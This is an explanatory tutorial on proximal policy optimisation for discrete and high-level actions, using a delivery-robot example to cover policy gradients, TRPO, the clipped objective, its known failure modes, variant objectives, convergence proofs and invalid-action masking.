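# Proximal policy optimisation for discrete and high-level decisions: how it works, why it is a common default, and how it fails

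## Background: learning to choose from a list of actions

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers at OpenAI published it in 2017. The program acts for a while, estimates which of its actions turned out better than usual, and adjusts itself to take those actions more often. PPO adds a way to discourage large adjustments based on a single batch of experience. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, a survey from November 2026, calls it the most widely used "on-policy" algorithm. PPO is a small modification of older methods and is hard to understand without knowing them.

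### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a delivery robot works in a long corridor. At each time step $t$ it receives a *state* $s_t$, which describes where it is, whether it is carrying a parcel and how much battery it has left. It picks an *action* $a_t$ from a list of three: left, right or wait. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward* $r_t$, a single number. The reward is 1 when a parcel reaches the recipient's door and 0 at every other step. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, which here ends when the robot delivers the parcel or its battery runs out.

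Because the list is finite, the robot has a *discrete* action space. If it instead had to set the torque of its motors, which is a real number, the space would be continuous. PPO works in both cases, but *Part 1* of OpenAI's Spinning Up tutorial says that some families of algorithms work directly in only one.

The robot's goal is a high *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with distant rewards counting for less:

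$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the shorter route is slightly favoured. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward would count, and a robot ten steps from the door would gain no return by moving towards it.

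A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights of a neural network. The network gives each action in the list a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The robot then draws its action at random from those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, because this randomness is its only way to find out what the other actions do.

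Two quantities describe how well things are going. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the robot follows policy $\pi$ from there on. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$, whatever the policy would have preferred, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The difference between them is the *advantage*:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

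Say the robot stands mid-corridor with a parcel, the recipient's door is to its right, and the battery is so low that wasted steps may cost the delivery. Some invented numbers for that state:

| Action | Probability under the policy | $Q$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.2 | 0.70 | −0.13 |
| right | 0.5 | 0.90 | +0.07 |
| wait | 0.3 | 0.80 | −0.03 |

The value of the state is the average of the $Q$ column weighted by the policy's probabilities, which is 0.83. Waiting has an expected return of 0.80, slightly below that average, so its advantage is negative. Advantages are always relative to the current policy. If the robot went right every time, the value would rise to 0.90 and the advantage of going right would shrink to zero. In practice nobody knows the true $Q$ or $V$, so a second network, the *critic*, estimates value from experience.

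### The policy gradient

We want to change the network's weights, $\theta$, to increase the expected return, $J(\theta)$. The natural tool is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises $J$ fastest. But $J$ depends on the corridor as well as the network, and we can't differentiate through the corridor.

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the tutorial, derives a way round this problem line by line. The probability of a whole episode is the product, over all its steps, of the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms in that sum do not contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero and the robot needs no model of how the corridor works. This leaves the gradient of the log-probability of each action the robot took, multiplied by the return of the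 episode.

Two refinements make the estimate less noisy without changing its average. Rewards that arrived before an action cannot be a consequence of it, so the sum can leave them out. It is also legitimate to subtract from the return any quantity that depends only on the state, and if that quantity is the value, the advantage appears. This gives the *policy gradient* in the form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take as their starting point:

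$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The hats mark estimates from a finite batch, and $N$ is the number of time steps in it. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in weight space that makes action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. The update moves the weights in that direction for actions that did better than average (positive advantage) and in the opposite direction for actions that did worse (negative advantage). An advantage of larger magnitude moves the weights further.

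The subtraction matters because all three $Q$ values in the table are positive. If the raw return were the multiplier, every action the robot tried would become more likely, including going left. Going right would come to be preferred only because its updates are slightly larger on average, and that difference takes many samples to show. With the advantage as the multiplier, the sign is correct in each row from the start, provided the critic's estimates are reasonably accurate.

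### Why old data goes stale

The average in that formula is over states and actions that the current policy produces, which is what *on-policy* means. Once the weights change, the batch in memory comes from the previous policy. Off-policy methods do not need data from the current policy. Q-learning, for example, estimates $Q$ directly and can learn from actions that any policy chose, as well as from human demonstrations.

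An update makes the old batch out of date in more than one way. Suppose it raises the probability of going right from 0.5 to 0.8. The old batch still contains "right" only half the time. A simple correction is to multiply each sample by the *probability ratio*, which is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. For "right" the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The change in states is harder to correct. A robot that goes right more often will spend more time at the far end of the corridor, where the old batch has few samples or none, and the per-action ratio does not account for this shift. The advantages in the batch are also out of date, since they measure actions against the old policy's average.

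Data can be somewhat stale unintentionally. In large systems, many copies of the agent, called workers, collect data in parallel. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, points out that this creates some difference between a worker's policy and the central one, even in methods that count as on-policy.

REINFORCE (1992), the oldest policy gradient algorithm, updates the policy once per batch of data and then discards the batch. Taking more steps on each batch would waste less data, but the quantity being optimised doesn't show when those extra steps make the policy worse. Programmers usually implement the policy gradient as a "loss" to minimise, and after the first step that loss is no longer connected to performance. According to OpenAI's tutorial, the loss can fall towards minus infinity while the policy gets worse, and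 usually does. The tutorial recommends watching the average return instead.

### Why the size of the step matters so much

In supervised learning, such as sorting photographs, an update that overshoots does limited harm because the photographs are still there and the next update can correct the mistake. Overshooting is more harmful for the robot because its policy determines what data it will see next. If a large step raises the probability of waiting to 0.99 in most states, the robot will stand still for almost all of the next batch. That batch contains no deliveries and all its rewards are zero, so once the critic has adjusted, every advantage is close to zero and the policy gradient gives almost no information about how to recover. Very small steps avoid this, but each one uses up a fresh batch, and collecting batches takes the most effort.

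Schulman and colleagues tested the objective with the probability ratio in it without limiting how much the policy could change. They optimised it for several passes over each batch on seven simulated robotics tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the average was −0.39. One task, a running "half cheetah", accounted for most of the poor result, so this is evidence that training can make a policy worse than random, but not that it does so on every problem.

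Keeping the change in the *weights* small is also not enough. OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, another page of the tutorial, notes that two policies with nearly the same weights can perform very differently. The softmax function shows part of the problem. If two actions have equal probability, adding 1 to the score of the first raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.73. If its probability was already 0.999, the same addition raises it only to 0.9996, a change too small to notice in the robot's behaviour. A sensible limit therefore has to refer to the probabilities.

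### Trust region policy optimisation

The standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal and grows as they become more different. It is about 0.12 for the first change above and about 0.0004 for the second, which matches the intuition that the first is large and the second negligible.

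Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, used it to control the size of each update. Their algorithm, TRPO, works with a *surrogate objective*, the batch average of probability ratio times advantage. At the old policy the surrogate has the same slope as the true expected return. A sufficiently small step that improves one therefore improves the other, but this fact alone gives no idea of what counts as small. So they proved a bound:

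$$\eta(\text{new}) \;\ge\; L(\text{new}) - C \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}, \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\eta$ is the true expected return, $L$ is the estimate of it from the old data, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage. Maximising the right-hand side exactly in every round would never make the policy worse.

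Unfortunately, the constant is enormous. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ comes to 39,600 times $\epsilon$, and under a penalty of that size the policy barely moves. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and imposes a hard limit:

$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \rho_t \hat A_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} D_t \le \delta$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio for the action at step $t$, and $D_t$ is the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ in state $s_t$. The policies that satisfy the constraint make up the *trust region*, where policies are close enough to the old one for the old batch to still be fairly reliable. All the experiments in the 2015 paper used $\delta = 0.01$. For the delivery robot, that would let the probability of going right rise from 0.50 to about 0.57 in one update, if every state changed by the same amount.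 A few states can change a good deal more, because the constraint covers only the average over states (a separate limit for each state was impractical). The proof of steady improvement applies to the version with the penalty and exact advantages, so it motivates TRPO but does not guarantee that TRPO will improve steadily.

TRPO solves the constrained problem using a linear approximation of the surrogate and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. The quadratic approximation requires a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. For the paper's game-playing network, which has 33,500 weights, the matrix would have more than a billion entries. TRPO avoids writing it out by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the matrix's products with particular vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient, and TRPO uses about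 ten per update. Since the approximations can be wrong, a line search then shortens the step until the real surrogate improves and the real KL divergence is within the limit. Without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that severely reduced performance.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, gives the heavy computation needed for these second-order calculations as the reason for seeking a replacement for TRPO. This is a fair criticism of a naive implementation, in which the matrix products would take up over 90% of the computation. It is less fair to the version in the 2015 paper, which computed these products on a tenth of the data and so reduced their total computation to roughly that of one gradient. The 2017 PPO paper makes the more practical criticisms that TRPO is complicated and does not work with networks that contain random noise,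 such as dropout, or that share weights between the policy and the critic.

TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk using continuous actions. A similar method with a fixed penalty instead of the constraint managed the easier tasks but never hopped or walked forwards, which is decent evidence that the hard limit explains the difference. TRPO was also tested on seven Atari games, where the player picks from a list of moves. The simpler of its two variants beat deep Q-learning, an established method for such games, on four and lost on three, including Breakout, where it scored 10.8 points against 168. Each game had a single run, so the small differences mean little. PPO keeps TRPO's surrogate but replaces the constraint with a clipped objective that ordinary gradient ascent can handle.

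### Single moves and whole subtasks

So far the robot has chosen single moves, each lasting one time step. It could also choose at a higher level whether to fetch a parcel, deliver it or recharge. A policy that chooses among such subtasks is a *high-level controller*. Each of its actions starts a *skill*, a lower-level policy that chooses left, right or wait at each time step until the subtask is over. The high-level controller also has three options, with a probability and an advantage for each, but it has far fewer decisions to learn from. In 600 time steps the robot makes 600 moves, but if each subtask lasts 40 steps, it chooses only 15 subtasks. Subtasks may also differ in length, which the discounting has to take into account, and a bad result may be due to the skill rather than the decision to start it.

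## The clipped objective, and why it does not strictly limit the update

PPO drops TRPO's hard limit on the KL divergence and instead changes the surrogate objective so that once an action's probability has moved far enough in the direction that increases the objective, moving it further brings no additional increase. This takes only a few extra lines of code, but it leaves no strict limit on how much the policy can change.

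### The objective

The formula that Schulman and colleagues proposed is

$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \min\Big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\Big)$$

As before, $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio for the action at step $t$ and $\hat A_t$ is its estimated advantage. The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged if it lies between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer endpoint. The *clip range* $\epsilon$ is often 0.2 and is unrelated to the $\epsilon$ in TRPO's bound.

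It is hard to tell at a glance what this does. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, the tutorial's page on the algorithm, gives a simpler equivalent: each sample contributes the smaller of $\rho_t \hat A_t$ and a constant, which is $(1+\epsilon)\hat A_t$ for a positive advantage and $(1-\epsilon)\hat A_t$ for a negative one. Each sample therefore has a single threshold, above 1 for good actions and below 1 for bad ones. With $\epsilon = 0.2$:

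| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Smaller of the two | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | on |
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | zero |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | on |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | on |

Suppose the delivery robot went right with probability 0.30 and the advantage was +2. Raising that probability to 0.36 brings the ratio to 1.2 and the sample's contribution from 2.0 to 2.4. Raising it further, to 0.45 for example, leaves the contribution at 2.4. If the advantage was −1 instead, lowering the probability increases the contribution only until the ratio reaches 0.8, at a probability of 0.24.

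In the third and fifth rows, the policy has moved the wrong way, making a good action rarer or a bad one more common. The unclipped product is then the smaller one, and the minimum is there to select it so that its gradient can still correct the mistake. If the ratio were simply clipped, without the minimum, a good action whose ratio had fallen to 0.5 would be outside the range and have zero gradient, so it could stay there. When Wang, He and colleagues (2019) removed the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, training failed on all six of their simulated robot tasks.

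The gradient of the whole objective is the policy gradient with two extra factors:

$$\nabla_\theta L^{\text{clip}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} I_t \, \rho_t \, \hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The switch $I_t$ is 0 if the advantage is positive and the ratio is above $1+\epsilon$, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio is below $1-\epsilon$. Otherwise it is 1. When the new policy equals the old one, every ratio and every switch is 1, so the formula equals the ordinary policy gradient.

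### One round of training

A full round goes as follows.

1. One or more copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The program stores the states, actions and rewards, along with the log-probability of each action.
2. The program uses the critic to estimate an advantage for every step.
3. It shuffles the rollout and splits it into minibatches. For each minibatch it recomputes the log-probabilities with the current weights, subtracts the stored ones, and exponentiates to get the ratios. It then takes one gradient step.
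4. It repeats step 3 for several epochs.
5. It discards the rollout and starts again, and the new policy becomes the old policy of the next round.

The gradient step usually optimises the clipped objective together with the critic's squared error and an entropy bonus that rewards spread-out action probabilities. The last two terms have adjustable weights.

In *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, from the open-source reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, each copy of the agent collects 2,048 environment steps per rollout by default, and the program makes 10 passes over them in minibatches of 64. With a single copy, that is 320 gradient steps per rollout. The stored probabilities stay the same throughout, so only the first gradient step is an exact policy gradient step in the sense above, and clipping has to limit the policy change over the other 319.

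### The 2017 comparison

The test in which the unrestricted surrogate scored −0.39 was part of a larger comparison of objectives in the original paper. It covered the same seven robotics tasks, with three random seeds each and a million time steps per run. The main rival was a KL penalty, which subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the unclipped surrogate. In the adaptive version, the program halves $\beta$ after a round in which the divergence was less than two thirds of a target, and doubles it if the divergence was more than one and a half times the target. The normalised scores, averaged over 21 runs (0 is a random policy, 1 the best result), were:

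| Objective | Settings | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | none | −0.39 |
| Clipping | $\epsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, **0.82**, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, **0.74**, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta$ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, **0.72**, 0.69 |

This is strong evidence that the surrogate needs some kind of restraint, but much weaker evidence that clipping is the best kind. The best clipped score is 0.08 higher than the best penalty score, but raising the clip range from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the clipped score by 0.12, which puts it below the best score for either type of penalty. The paper reports no error bars for these averages.

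All seven tasks also had continuous actions, with a policy that output the mean of a Gaussian distribution. The paper tested PPO on Atari games too, where actions come from a list, but there it compared PPO with other algorithms rather than comparing clipping with a penalty. So the best-known evidence for clipping does not directly concern discrete choices. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) observe in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* that clipping nevertheless became so standard that researchers often don't mention it when describing their experiments.

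### The first step is unrestrained

Ratios can move outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 because clipping is not a hard limit. Wang and colleagues recorded ratios above 4 on all six robot tasks, and on three of the tasks more than 30% of samples were outside the range at the end of a round.

One cause is the first gradient step, which clipping does not affect, however large the step is, because every ratio starts at 1, inside the range. In the earlier softmax example, adding 1 to an action's score raised its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, a ratio of 1.46. Adding more than about 0.41 would be enough to exceed the upper limit of 1.2. Clipping then sets the gradient for that sample to zero, but only after the policy has moved.

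Hsu and colleagues built a one-dimensional problem where such a jump does lasting damage. The reward has a single narrow peak and is pure noise elsewhere. PPO found the peak and concentrated its policy there, but after about ten rounds the policy moved into the noisy region, where it had little chance of finding the peak again. They used a Gaussian policy, which makes the problem worse because its gradient grows as the distribution narrows, so one unusual sample can cause a huge step. A softmax policy is safer in this respect because the gradient of a log-probability with respect to any one score is never larger than 1, but a high learning rate can still cause the jump.

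The usual remedy is to stop training on a rollout early if the average KL divergence between the old and new policies gets too high. OpenAI's tutorial code allows up to 80 gradient steps on the policy per rollout, with a KL target of 0.01. Stable-Baselines3 offers the same check on the grounds that clipping is "not enough to prevent large update", but leaves it off by default. When turned on, it stops training on the rollout once the estimated divergence exceeds 1.5 times the target.

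Early stopping can easily be a tighter limit than clipping. If half the ratios in a batch were 0.8 and the other half 1.2, the average KL divergence would be about 0.02, twice the tutorial's target. But stopping doesn't undo the step that went too far. A KL penalty doesn't help with the first step either, because the two policies start out equal, where the divergence is at its minimum and the penalty has zero slope. TRPO uses a line search to shorten steps that go too far. PPO relies on the learning rate to limit step size, sometimes together with a cap on the size of the gradient.

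### Clipped samples do not pull back

Later steps can push a ratio further outside the clipping range even after its own sample has stopped contributing. Suppose the robot went right at two neighbouring positions in the corridor and both advantages were positive. At the first position the ratio is now 1.25, so the gradient from that sample is zero. At the second it is 1.10, so its gradient is still nonzero. The network uses the same weights for both states, and their inputs are similar, so a step that makes "right" more likely at the second position also makes it more likely at the first, where the clipped sample has no gradient to counter the change. Optimisers with momentum push the ratio out further, because they retain part of the earlier gradients and keep moving the weights in the old direction for a while.

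Wang and colleagues proved that if the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that would also raise a clipped sample's unclipped product, a small enough step will always move that sample's ratio further outside the clipping range. Across a million samples, this condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. Such interference between states can get worse when the network's features collapse, which a later section covers.

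Clipping still does something. When they widened the clip range to 0.6, or removed clipping altogether, the ratios became far larger and performance collapsed on every robot task. (How much of PPO's stability comes instead from the coding details that Engstrom and colleagues studied is a question for the section on default settings.)

The natural fix is to make stray samples pull back. A KL penalty does this from the second step onwards. *Rollback*, one of the changes that Wang and colleagues tried, does it only outside the clip range. It replaces the flat part of the objective with a downward slope. For a positive advantage and a ratio above $1+\epsilon$, the sample contributes

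$$\big[-\alpha \rho_t + (1+\alpha)(1+\epsilon)\big]\hat A_t$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and an advantage of +2, the contribution peaks at 2.4 when the ratio is 1.2 and falls to 2.22 when it is 1.5. This version did much better than plain PPO on four of the six robot tasks but made no significant difference on Atari. Wang and colleagues suspect that a limit on ratios restricts already improbable actions the most, so enforcing it more firmly hurts exploration in discrete tasks. I would give the Atari result little weight, though, because those runs used $\alpha = 0.01$, which makes the pull far weaker. *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm* (2020) also objects that the search can oscillate around the best policy when ratios are extremely large, and that $\alpha$ needs tuning for each problem.

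Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, go further and do without clipping. Their objective for each sample is

$$\rho_t \hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

This is a parabola in the ratio that peaks at $1+\epsilon$ for good actions and $1-\epsilon$ for bad ones. The gradient moves the ratio towards the peak and weakens as the ratio approaches it. Beyond the peak, the gradient reverses and strengthens with distance, so a sample has zero gradient only when its ratio is exactly at the peak.

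One experiment compared PPO with Simple Policy Optimization on six robot tasks, using policy networks of three and seven layers. It measured the average distance of the probability ratios from 1 in each batch and recorded the largest average. With three layers, PPO's largest average was below 0.23 on four tasks but in the thousands on the other two. With seven layers, it ranged from 113 to 4,019. Simple Policy Optimization stayed below 0.2 in every case. Tighter control of the ratios did not always bring higher returns. PPO earned more on three of the six tasks with the smaller network, though it earned less on all six with the larger one. The other settings stayed the same as the networks grew, so part of PPO's collapse may be due to a learning rate that no longer suited the network.

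### Actions that the ratio misses

The ratio for a sample depends only on the probability of the action the robot took, so the rest of the distribution can change without affecting it. Suppose the old probabilities of left, right and wait were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the robot went right. A new policy with probabilities 0.0001, 0.5 and 0.4999 has a ratio of 1 for that sample, but the KL divergence is about 1.37, more than a hundred times TRPO's limit of 0.01. The divergence grows without bound as the probability of going left approaches zero. Wang and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever there are at least three actions.

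Xie and colleagues reply that this is an extreme case built on a single sample. In a large batch, other samples will include left and wait, and their ratios will reflect the change. Averaged over the old policy's actions, the distance of the ratio from 1 is twice the *total variation distance*, a reasonable measure of how far a policy has moved. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or 0.2 in the example. So clipping does act as a kind of trust region, but only on average and only if the ratios stay near the clipping range.

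Truly PPO, the final algorithm of Wang and colleagues, checks the KL divergence in each sampled state instead of the ratio. The divergence is easy to compute with a finite list of actions, because the network outputs every action's probability. If the divergence exceeds a threshold and the sample's product has improved, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the objective. On two of the robot tasks, Hopper and Walker2d, it needed 62% and 54% as many steps as PPO to reach a set score. On Atari, with four seeds per game, the versions that used the KL divergence beat those that used the ratio on five of six games, and Truly PPO nearly doubled PPO's final score on Breakout. The Atari results are more relevant to discrete choices than the 2017 comparison, though six games is a small sample.

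Truly PPO also has a proof that performance never falls, but the proof assumes exact optimisation, measures divergence by its largest value over all states, and uses the same very large penalty constant as TRPO's theory. The robot experiments set this constant to 5.

### Bad actions that become more likely

When an action with a negative advantage has become more likely, clipping does not remove its gradient, and the sample's contribution to the objective has no lower bound. Suppose an action had probability 0.001 under the policy that collected the data and has probability 0.1 now. The ratio is 100, so with an advantage of −1 the contribution is −100, and the gradient on the log-probability is 100 times what it would be at a ratio of 1. The gradient is in the right direction, but one sample can dominate the whole minibatch.

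This is most likely when the data come from policies well behind the current one. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, faced it while training an agent for *Honor of Kings*, a battle game in which the agent chooses buttons, directions and targets from lists. They ran up to 600,000 processor cores, and the learner received data from many different versions of the policy. Their remedy, *dual clipping*, adds a floor for negative advantages:

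$$\max\Big(\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\hat A_t\big),\; c\,\hat A_t\Big)$$

Ye and colleagues set $c = 3$, so the sample above contributes −3 instead of −100. Its gradient is now zero, so it no longer causes an outsized step, but it also no longer corrects the policy. The bad action keeps its raised probability until other samples or a fresh rollout lower it. The finished agent won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches, but they never tested it without dual clipping, so we can't tell how much dual clipping contributed to that result. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used dual clipping again to avoid unstable training.

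The remedies can work against each other. The table below gives the slope of one sample's contribution with respect to its ratio, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $c = 3$. The sample pushes the action's probability up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative.

| Objective | Advantage +2, ratio 1.5 | Advantage −1, ratio 1.5 | Advantage −1, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | −1 | −1 |
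| PPO with ratio rollback | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| PPO with dual clipping | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Simple Policy Optimization | −3 | −3.5 | −496 |

Multiplying each slope by the ratio gives the slope with respect to the log-probability, which in the last column is −100 for PPO and −49,600 for Simple Policy Optimization. The parabola suits fresh data, where it should keep ratios from growing as large as the one in that column. On stale data like Tencent's, it would greatly magnify the problem that dual clipping removes.

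### What the convergence proofs cover

There are still several proofs that versions of PPO eventually find a good policy. The most ambitious concern global convergence, where the policy approaches the best one possible. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) proves this first for a policy stored as a table of probabilities, assuming exact advantages and infinitely many visits to every action in every state. It then proves it for two-layer neural networks, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The clip range affects only the constant factor in this error. However, the paper's algorithm computes an improved set of probabilities directly and then trains the network to imitate them, instead of following the gradient of the clipped objective through the network.

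A more modest goal is a *stationary point*, where the gradient of the true expected return is zero. This need not be a good policy, since the gradient is also close to zero for the robot that almost always waits. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, treat PPO as policy gradient ascent with some error in each step after the first. They show that this error grows at most in proportion to how far the weights have moved since the rollout. If the algorithm takes $K$ steps of size $\eta$ on each of $C$ rollouts, and the gradients are exact, then the smallest squared gradient it encounters is at most

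$$\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta C K} + \frac{1}{6}\eta^2 (K-1)(2K-1) R^2 G^2$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the initial distance from the best possible return, and $R$ and $G$ are constants of the problem. More steps per rollout shrink the first term and enlarge the second, so reusing data helps until the error from old data outweighs the gain. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, a smooth policy and advantage estimates with limited error. It also drops every sample whose ratio is outside the range, whatever the sign of the advantage. Wang and colleagues made the same simplification when they removed the minimum, and it failed on all six robot tasks, so the theorem does not explain why the real objective works better.

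Döring and colleagues take the advantage estimates as given, but in practice the critic and the policy learn at the same time and affect each other. Su, Liu and colleagues analyse both together in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (October 2026), including the real clipping rule and the repeated use of each rollout. They prove that the average squared gradient and the critic's average squared error can both shrink in proportion to $T^{-2/5}$, where $T$ is the number of gradient steps. Halving the bound takes between five and six times as many steps. This rate requires larger rollouts and a smaller permitted KL divergence as $T$ increases.

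The assumptions are demanding:

- The expected return is a smooth function of the weights, and the advantages are bounded and not normalised (Stable-Baselines3 normalises them by default).
- The critic can represent the true values exactly, and its own training problem is well behaved near the solution.
- Every relevant action keeps at least some fixed minimum probability, although successful training tends to push bad actions towards zero.
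- There are finitely many possible episodes or, in a second version of the result, finitely many states and actions and a critic that stores one value per state.
- The average KL divergence from the old policy stays below a set limit at every gradient step.

The policy's learning rate must also be small enough relative to the critic's, unless the advantages use full observed returns.

The theorem assumes a limit on the KL divergence, which clipping does not enforce. The result therefore fits PPO with reliable early stopping better than PPO with clipping alone. It also gives reason to doubt that a narrower clip range is always safer. For a fixed KL limit, the part of the error bound due to clipping is proportional to $(1 + 1/\epsilon)^2$, so reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.1 makes that part more than three times larger, because clipping discards gradients that the policy could have used.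 The actual error may behave differently, since this is only an upper bound. Su and colleagues state that their guarantees "do not cover unrestricted neural PPO", the form most people run.

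## Choosing among discrete actions, and getting stuck on the second best

Su and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that every relevant action keeps some minimum probability. In practice, PPO can put nearly all its probability on a good action and stop sampling the best one. Whether this happens depends on how the network's output becomes an action and how far one update can change an action's probability.

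### From scores to a sampled action

The policy network's scores, also called *logits*, can be any real numbers. For an action $a$ with score $z_a$, the softmax function gives the probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

For the delivery robot, scores of 0, 0.92 and 0.41 for left, right and wait give probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three doesn't change them. To pick an action, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. The robot goes left if the number is below 0.2, goes right if it is between 0.2 and 0.7, and waits if it is above 0.7.

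Raising the probability of one action lowers the total probability of the others. The gradient of $\log \pi(a)$ is $1 - \pi(a)$ with respect to the score of action $a$ and $-\pi(b)$ with respect to the score of every other action $b$. If the robot went right and the advantage was positive, the update raises the score for right in proportion to 0.5 and lowers the scores for left and wait in proportion to 0.2 and 0.3.

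Before training, all the scores should be close together, so that the robot tries every action. OpenAI's official code does this by scaling the initial weights of the policy's output layer by 0.01, compared with about 1.41 for the hidden layers, and setting the constant terms to zero (*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, ICLR Blog Track, 2022). Scores of −0.02, 0 and 0.02, for example, give probabilities of 0.327, 0.333 and 0.340.

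During training, the entropy bonus works against the tendency to concentrate on one action. The entropy of a policy in a given state is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the policy always picks the same one. With three actions, the maximum is 1.10. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 have an entropy of 1.03, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11. Clipping does not affect the entropy bonus, so the bonus still has a gradient in states where the sample's ratio has left the clip range. The official settings weight the bonus at 0.01 for Atari games and 0 for simulated robots.

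### Ruling out illegal actions

Some actions are impossible in some states. At the left end of the corridor, the robot can't go left. The program can *mask* that action by replacing its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying the softmax. The probability of going left is then practically zero, and the other probabilities grow in proportion, to 0.625 for right and 0.375 for wait.

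*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that masking still gives a proper policy gradient, even though the mask alters the policy from outside. In each state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem applies to the masked policy. The constant does not depend on the network's weights, so the masked score has zero gradient. In the paper's example, four actions have equal scores and the program samples the first. Without a mask, the gradient of that action's log-probability is 0.75 for its own score and −0.25 for each of the others. If the third action is illegal and masked, the gradients for the four scores are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33.

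The program must apply the same mask when it recomputes the probabilities for learning. Suppose it stored the masked probability of going right, 0.625, and later recomputed it without the mask as 0.5. The ratio would be 0.8 before any learning, already at the edge of the clip range. With hundreds of illegal actions, the ratio could be close to zero, and every sample with a negative advantage would then have no gradient. The ICLR Blog Track guide recommends checking that every ratio is exactly 1 in the first minibatch of each round, which catches this bug.

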